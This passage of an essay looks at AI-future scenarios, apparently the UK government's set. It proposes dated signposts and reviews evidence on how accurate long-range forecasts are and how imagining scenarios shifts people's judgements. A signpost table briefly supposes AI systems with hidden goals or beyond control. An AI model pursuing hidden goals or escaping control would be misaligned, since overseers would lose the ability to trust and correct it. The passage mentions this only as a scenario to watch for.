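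In September, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI, which is a similarly ambiguous sign. The agreement is a small step towards the cooperation in "Augmented Growth", but it could also fit the arms race in "Take-Off". GO-Science compares that race to the Cold War, when the two sides talked regularly and signed treaties while building more weapons.

Events since June cannot settle how capable AI will be in 2030. This is almost inevitable given the design of the five scenarios, which look much alike until the end of 2028. Progress in "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier" slows only after 2028, and the sudden job losses in "Transformation Economy" and "Take-Off" begin in 2029. Even spectacular progress in 2026 is therefore poor evidence against a later slowdown.

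### Choosing the next signposts

The most useful signposts for this set are therefore still ahead. The stories contain several that officials could turn into dated tests:

| Event to define and watch for | Scenarios it would favour | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies' valuations fall sharply in 2028 and progress slows | Slow Burn, Open Frontier | Which of the two |
| The best downloadable models are 18 months behind at the end of 2028 | Transformation Economy over Open Frontier | Whether AI then takes off |
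| In 2029, most firms that adopt AI cut remote staff instead of expanding output | Transformation Economy, Take-Off | Whether the systems are under control |
| Outside auditors find that AI-led research keeps speeding up, without diminishing returns | Take-Off | Whether the systems have hidden goals |

Waiting for these events would be too slow for some decisions. By the time a ministry sees firms cutting remote staff in 2029, it may have missed the chance to train people beforehand. An earlier signal, such as a fall in job advertisements for remote work, would give it more time but also cause more false alarms, since an ordinary recession could produce the same fall.

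The set of scenarios also needs a review date. GO-Science's two editions are dated 29 months apart, long enough for time horizons to grow about a hundredfold at METR's 131-day doubling time. A yearly check seems more sensible, with an extra one after an event like the July break-in. Most checks need not lead to new scenarios, because if the scenarios changed every few months, departments would soon be planning from different versions.

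Officials should decide how to measure each sign before the first check. For example, two official British documents give different estimates of how far downloadable models lag behind private ones. GO-Science puts the lag at around three months and AISI at four to eight months, both relying on outside data. If next year's team switched from one source to the other, it could report that the lag had doubled when nothing had changed.

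## How accurate and how useful foresight has been

A yearly review can show that a single scenario has failed, as "AI Disappoints" did. Judging a whole method requires either a long record of forecasts, to see how often they came true, or an experiment, to test whether people judge or decide better when they work with scenarios.

### How often technology forecasts came true

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) scored 81 forecasts about 2020, made between 1991 and 2000 by five authors or groups. Ten senior US Army scientists judged a forecast correct if anyone in a technologically developed country had demonstrated a finished and tested system, offered one for sale or begun to use one, even experimentally. They could also give partial credit. The average score was 0.76.

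That rule is generous, because a technology that arrived in 2001 counted as a correct forecast for 2020, and so did a system that no army had bought. The study also left out technologies that nobody had predicted. Kott and Perconti acknowledge that this is a serious gap, since a country can lose a war to a weapon it failed to foresee. Their conclusion that such forecasts help in managing research was convenient for them, as both held senior posts at the Army's research laboratory. They repeated it for NATO's staff college in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), giving the accuracy as "76% or better".

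A project for the US Defense Department used a stricter rule and found much lower accuracy. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) tested whether nine features of a forecast affected its accuracy. A forecast counted as accurate only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's time horizon, before or after the predicted year. According to Kott and Perconti, 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead met this standard, compared with 14% of longer ones.

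The same forecast can pass under one rule and fail under the other. Suppose someone predicted in 1996 that a robot scout would exist in 2020. The forecast looks 24 years ahead, so the stricter rule, used by Fye et al., accepts any date from late 2012 to early 2027. A robot that appeared in 2005 would count as a success for Kott and Perconti and a failure for Fye et al., and the results would be reversed for one that appeared in 2025. The gap between 76% and 14% therefore doesn't show that military forecasters were five times as good.

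Measured success rates also depend on which forecasts are checked. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) gives the numbers for a larger study that Carie Mullins completed for the same project in 2012. Analysts found 2,279 forecasts in 300 documents and thought 2,092 specific enough to assess, but they verified only 1,055. If the other 1,037 were harder to check because the technology had never appeared, the true success rate was lower than the reported one.

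Fye et al. found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while methods based on data were best at predicting when. Shorter-term forecasts were more accurate. Mullins's later study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), again found that trend analysis beat expert opinion, but found no difference in accuracy between forecasts of ten years, 11 to 20 years and more than 20 years. In both studies, events came earlier than predicted about as often as later.

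In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn, who gave scenarios their name, and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002) asked eight experts to rate these forecasts, and about 45% passed. The best-rated forecasts included widespread business use of computers, and the worst included human hibernation for months or years. In *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016), the researcher Luke Muehlhauser points out that Kahn and Wiener had said they would probably agree with 90–95% of the list, and he considers them hugely overconfident.

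The scenarios in the same book are much harder to score. Kahn and Wiener warned that their main projection might have less than a 1% chance of happening and still be more likely than any single alternative. A mismatch between the projection and what the year 2000 was actually like would not count against that claim.

| Study | Forecasts | What counted as correct | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
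| Kott and Perconti | 81 on military technology in 2020 | A working system existed by then, with partial credit | 76% |
| Fye et al. | Technology events with a predicted year | The event came within 30% of the forecast's length | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Albright | 100 innovations expected by 2000 | Eight experts gave a good enough average rating | About 45% |

### Why long-range records are hard to learn from

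In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Muehlhauser examined these studies for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know how far to trust forecasts of ten years or more. He concluded that very little can be learned from them. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and it isn't clear whether a program that could only pass IQ tests would count. Even precise forecasts require judgement to score. One from 1980 put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, so the scorer has to decide whether a 4% error counts as a success.

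Few forecasters said how sure they were. Getting half of one's predictions right is a fine result for someone who gave each a 50% chance, but a terrible one for someone who gave each 90%. The difficulty of the questions is also hard to judge. Muehlhauser would like to compare old forecasts with a simple alternative, such as a poll of educated people at the time or an extension of the existing trend, but such comparisons seldom exist. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had both stated probabilities and simple comparisons, so its results are more informative than those of most older studies, although its scored questions covered only a few years.

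The headline percentages from different studies are not comparable. Comparisons within a single study are safer, because the judges applied the same rule to every forecast, and three studies found that forecasts about computing or information technology were more accurate than others. Albright found that about 80% of the 1967 forecasts on computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. Kott and Perconti found average accuracy scores of 0.87 for technologies that gather or process information and 0.65 for those with physical effects, such as guns and vehicles. Fye et al. also found forecasts about computers and robots more accurate than the rest. Perhaps the computing questions were easier. Albright's explanation is that computers had been getting steadily better and cheaper for years by 1967, so forecasters had a trend to follow.

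### What Tetlock's experts could see 25 years ahead

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided many of these problems by asking experts for probabilities of clearly defined events. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covers forecasts made mostly one to five years ahead. The experts beat chance, but they struggled to beat well-informed people from other fields, or the simple rule of assuming that events would keep happening at their usual rate. People often cite the book as proof that experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, a reading that Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) reject in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. They also note that Tetlock didn't test in the book whether forecasting is futile beyond five years.

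For a few questions in 1988 and 1997, forecasters estimated the probability that each country on a list would declare itself a nuclear power or have its borders change within 25 years. The last of these periods ended in 2022. Tetlock and colleagues scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't.

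On nuclear proliferation, specialists averaged 0.034 and other forecasters 0.057, where lower is better. The specialists also beat the rule of predicting no change and a rule that used the actual frequency of change, which nobody could have known beforehand. On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, so expertise made no real difference. As forecasts reached further ahead, errors grew about 2.5 times as fast on borders as on nuclear weapons.

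A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, restates the nuclear result as how often forecasters would have rated a country that acquired nuclear weapons as more likely to do so than one that didn't. On the 25-year forecasts, the figure was about 97% for specialists and 89% for generalists. The follow-up suggests that the questions may have been fairly easy, which seems likely, since anyone following the news in 1997 would have thought Pakistan more likely than Sweden to acquire nuclear weapons.

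The study was small, with 13 forecasters in 1988, only four of them nuclear specialists, and 34 in 1997. They had to give probabilities in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of the answers were zero. Only three countries on the list became declared nuclear powers, so one different event could have changed the result. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that the specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had built a bomb by 2022 and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. The result is still enough to show that some forecasts 25 years ahead can be useful. It gives less reason to trust forecasts on subjects where change is fast and specialists disagree about its causes.

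### The record on AI

Gruetzemacher and colleagues judge that most early attempts to forecast AI were ineffective, with one good exception. In 1995 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the line. It reached the level of the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, the year a computer beat him. They had an accepted rating scale and 30 years of data to work with, which did not exist for machine intelligence in general, the subject of most other forecasts.

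The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, provides a longer series of short-term forecasts, with up to ten predictions in each edition for the following 12 months. State of AI Report's *Predictions* grades 69 of them from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong, a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partly right ones. The page also gives rates of 53% and 59%, which match the figures without the 2025 edition, where only two of ten predictions were fully right. The publisher grades its own predictions, but it also deliberately chooses unusual events, so a success rate near one half could reflect real skill, though readers can't tell without a stated probability for each prediction.

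Technology forecasts as a whole have been too early about as often as too late, and the 2022 tournament's forecasts of AI test scores were too low. The record therefore doesn't support a general correction, such as adding five years to every AI forecast.

### Imagining an event makes it seem likelier

Experiments on scenario thinking began with the worrying finding that imagining an event can make it seem more likely. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978) describes how the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning the 1976 American presidential election and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning, before the vote took place. Each group then thought the outcome it had imagined more likely, though it had learned nothing new about the election. Carroll found the same effect with a college football team's season. His explanation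 is that people judge an event's likelihood partly by how easily it comes to mind, and imagining it once makes it easier to imagine again.

In *Self-Relevant Scenarios as Mediators of Likelihood Estimates and Compliance* (1982), Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter found that people who imagined being arrested or winning a contest came to think that event more likely to happen to them. In another experiment, they visited homeowners in Arizona shortly before cable television became available there. Some homeowners heard about its benefits, while others had to imagine themselves enjoying them. About 20% of the first group later subscribed, compared with about 47% of the second. A company that publishes a vivid story about life with its AI products may therefore change what readers buy as well as what they expect.

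Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 professional forecasters at a conference in Istanbul in 1982 (*Extensional versus Intuitive Reasoning*, 1983). One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second event can't be more likely than the first, because it is one way the first could happen. Yet the average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the first event and 0.47% for the second.

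The invasion gave a reason for the break in relations, and a story is easier to believe when it includes a reason. The experiment suggests that even professionals can overlook the problem with long chains of events like the one in *AI 2027*.

### Wider ranges, and probabilities that add up to too much

Other experiments gave more encouraging results. In *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), Paul Schoemaker, who had worked with Shell's planners, reports that business students gave wider ranges when estimating uncertain quantities after they had worked with scenarios. People usually make such ranges too narrow. Wider ranges would help someone whose ranges should contain the answer 90% of the time but contain it only half the time. They would not help someone whose ranges were already about right, and a range so wide that it covers everything is useless to a planner.

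Tetlock found the opposite problem when he asked experts to work through scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan. In *Expert Political Judgment*, he reports that the experts considered several possible futures in detail, found reasons for each, and then gave mutually exclusive futures probabilities that added up to more than 100%. The exercise mostly didn't change the estimates of the people he calls hedgehogs, who explain events through one big idea. The effect was strongest among foxes, who draw on many ideas and are usually better forecasters. Foxes could see how almost any scenario might happen, so they gave too much weight to too many of them, and their forecasts became less accurate.

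Splitting a possibility into parts is enough to make it seem more likely, even without a story. In 1994 Tversky and Derek Koehler asked Stanford students to estimate the chance that a randomly chosen death in the United States was from natural causes. The average answer was 58%. When others estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the answers added up to 73%.

An invented example shows how one exercise can both help and harm. An official gives continued AI progress an 80% chance and splits the other 20% among four alternatives. After working through a scenario for each alternative, she lowers continued progress to 70% and gives the alternatives 30%, 20%, 15% and 15%, for a total of 150%. If she scales the numbers down to total 100%, continued progress falls to 47%.

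Whether this helps depends on how good her first estimate was:

| Real chance of continued progress | Expected Brier score at 80% | Expected Brier score at 47% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.27 |

If the real chance was 50%, she had been overconfident and the exercise improved her forecast, but if it was 80%, the exercise made a good forecast much worse. She made the same change either way, and she couldn't tell from the scenarios which was true. Schoemaker's students and Tetlock's foxes may have responded in much the same way from different starting points.

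The form in which people give their forecasts also matters. When they estimate a range, they have to widen it to include a new possibility, which helps those who had been too sure. But a list of separate futures encourages people to add a little probability to each one they can picture, and over a long list these additions become large. Organisers can at least require the probabilities to add up to 100%, and ask for them both before and after the exercise.

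Scenarios can also have no effect. In 2000 Ian Newby-Clark and colleagues reported experiments in which people predicted when they would finish a task. Those who first wrote a pessimistic scenario still gave much the same dates as everyone else, because they didn't find their own scenarios plausible. Officials who read "Take-Off" and then keep their existing plan may likewise have found it implausible.

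### Experiments with decisions and scored forecasts

An exercise might improve a decision even if it distorts people's probability estimates. Shardul Phadnis and colleagues tested this in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2015) by asking transport professionals to judge investments in freight infrastructure before and after using scenarios. The professionals came to favour an investment more if it would be useful in the scenario they had seen, and less if it would not. Those who had used several scenarios also tended to prefer more flexible investments.

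These experiments are good evidence that scenarios change what experienced people recommend, and that the recommendation depends on which scenarios they see. An official who shows a minister only the three UK scenarios with highly capable AI can expect more support for AI spending than one who shows all five. The experiments don't show that the new recommendations were better, because it may take decades to learn whether a road or port built today was worth building. Flexibility also costs money, so a flexible investment is a poor choice if the future turns out as expected.

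A test of accuracy needs random assignment and questions that can be scored soon. The Good Judgment Project, a team that Tetlock helped to lead, came close to such a test in a forecasting tournament run by American intelligence agencies. In its first year, 2011–12, it randomly assigned volunteers to training in probability, training in scenarios or no training. Barbara Mellers and colleagues (2014) report that the probability training improved accuracy more than the scenario training did, even though the scenario training warned people against giving probabilities that add up to more than 100%. The project built its later training around probability.

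This result is evidence against using scenarios to improve short-term forecasts. It is weaker evidence about the value of a scenario for 2030, since Muehlhauser notes that most of the project's questions looked only one to six months ahead. Over a few months, the best prediction is often that little will change, so practice at imagining change is unlikely to help much.

### What Shell's success shows

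Supporters of scenarios usually cite Shell rather than experiments. Its planners warned management a year before the oil embargo and had sound reasons, based on their study of the oil exporters. The case shows that careful study of other people's motives can reveal a danger that extrapolating a trend would miss.

This episode is much weaker as evidence for the scenario method. The same study of exporters could have gone into an ordinary forecast that gave the probability of a price rise. A set of scenarios has more chances to match events than a single forecast, and people remember the one that matched. They can also misremember how likely they thought it was. In 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various outcomes of President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow were, then later asked them to recall their answers. The students tended to recall giving higher probabilities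 than they actually had to outcomes they believed had happened. Managers who saw several scenarios in 1972 may likewise remember finding the right one more convincing than they did at the time.

There is also the question of which companies people talk about. Suppose that 50 companies write scenarios and each has a 5% chance of matching a great shock by luck. The chance that at least one of them does is:

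1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

Business schools would then teach that company's story, and nobody would hear about the other 49. These figures are invented, but successes do get picked out in this way. Shell's less successful decisions get far less attention. In 1973 it bought into Gulf Oil's nuclear reactor business, which soon lost its orders for large reactors. In 1995 it planned to sink the Brent Spar, an oil storage buoy, in the Atlantic, but gave up after protests and boycotts it had not prepared for. One success and two failures don't show whether scenario planning helps either, since a company might have made more mistakes without its planners.

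Comparing many companies is a better way to judge whether foresight is useful. René Rohrbeck and Menes Etingue Kum (2018) rated companies' foresight practices in 2008 and looked at their results in 2015, so the results couldn't have influenced the ratings. Companies whose practices matched their needs were 33% more profitable than average. But good managers may invest in foresight and also make their companies profitable in other ways, and only an experiment could show whether foresight itself raised profits.

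### How much of this applies to AI

The findings of the accuracy studies apply best to forecasts of AI's measurable inputs and test scores. Computing power, the cost of using a model and task time horizons are trends like those that helped forecasters in 1967 and the chess program ratings that helped them in 1995. Forecasts of what AI will be able to do also resemble the military forecasts, because a working system is enough to make them correct. Forecasts of jobs and growth also depend on people adopting the technology, and Mullins found economic forecasts the least accurate of any field. A forecast of AI's coding ability in 2028 therefore deserves more trust than a forecast of programmers' wages, even when the same panel supplies both.

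Tetlock's long-range results are harder to apply to AGI because it has no record like the one his nuclear specialists had, with decades of cases in which countries had sought a bomb and either built one or given up. Some narrower AI questions may be closer to the ones he studied, such as which countries will be able to make the most advanced chips in ten years, because factories take years to build and few countries have the skills.

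The findings on imagination probably apply to AI scenarios too, since they concern how people think and have held for elections, illnesses, wars and television. AI scenarios are more detailed than the sentence or two in most of the experiments, which could make the effect stronger. The effect could also wear off within weeks, or readers who know the subject well could resist it. The existing studies don't show how far *AI 2027* moved its readers' estimates, or whether it made them more or less accurate.

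Scenario writers have done little to test whether scenarios help the people who use them. The reports on the UK, OECD and Centre for Future Generations scenarios describe no experiment comparing people who used them with people who didn't. Barnett and colleagues reviewed 59 computing papers and found that they used scenarios for five purposes, including learning what people need, provoking ethical reflection and anticipating risks. None of the five was to make people's judgement more accurate.

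*Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024), an earlier experiment by three of the same researchers, used GPT-4 to write short scenarios about harms from AI, with and without a law requiring AI-generated content to be labelled. The 234 people who rated the scenarios thought the law would reduce harms to work and well-being but would do little for security or social cohesion. The study measured what people believed after reading the scenarios, so it can't show whether the law would have those effects.

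A government could run a more useful test at little cost. It could randomly give half of 200 officials the UK scenarios and the other half a plain briefing with the same facts, then ask everyone for ranges they are 90% confident in for 20 figures due within a year, such as the share of firms using AI. If the scenario group's ranges contained the true figure 80% of the time and the other group's 60%, without being uselessly wide, the scenarios would have helped. The result would apply only to the coming year, and the officials who gave the best ranges might still be wrong about 2030.
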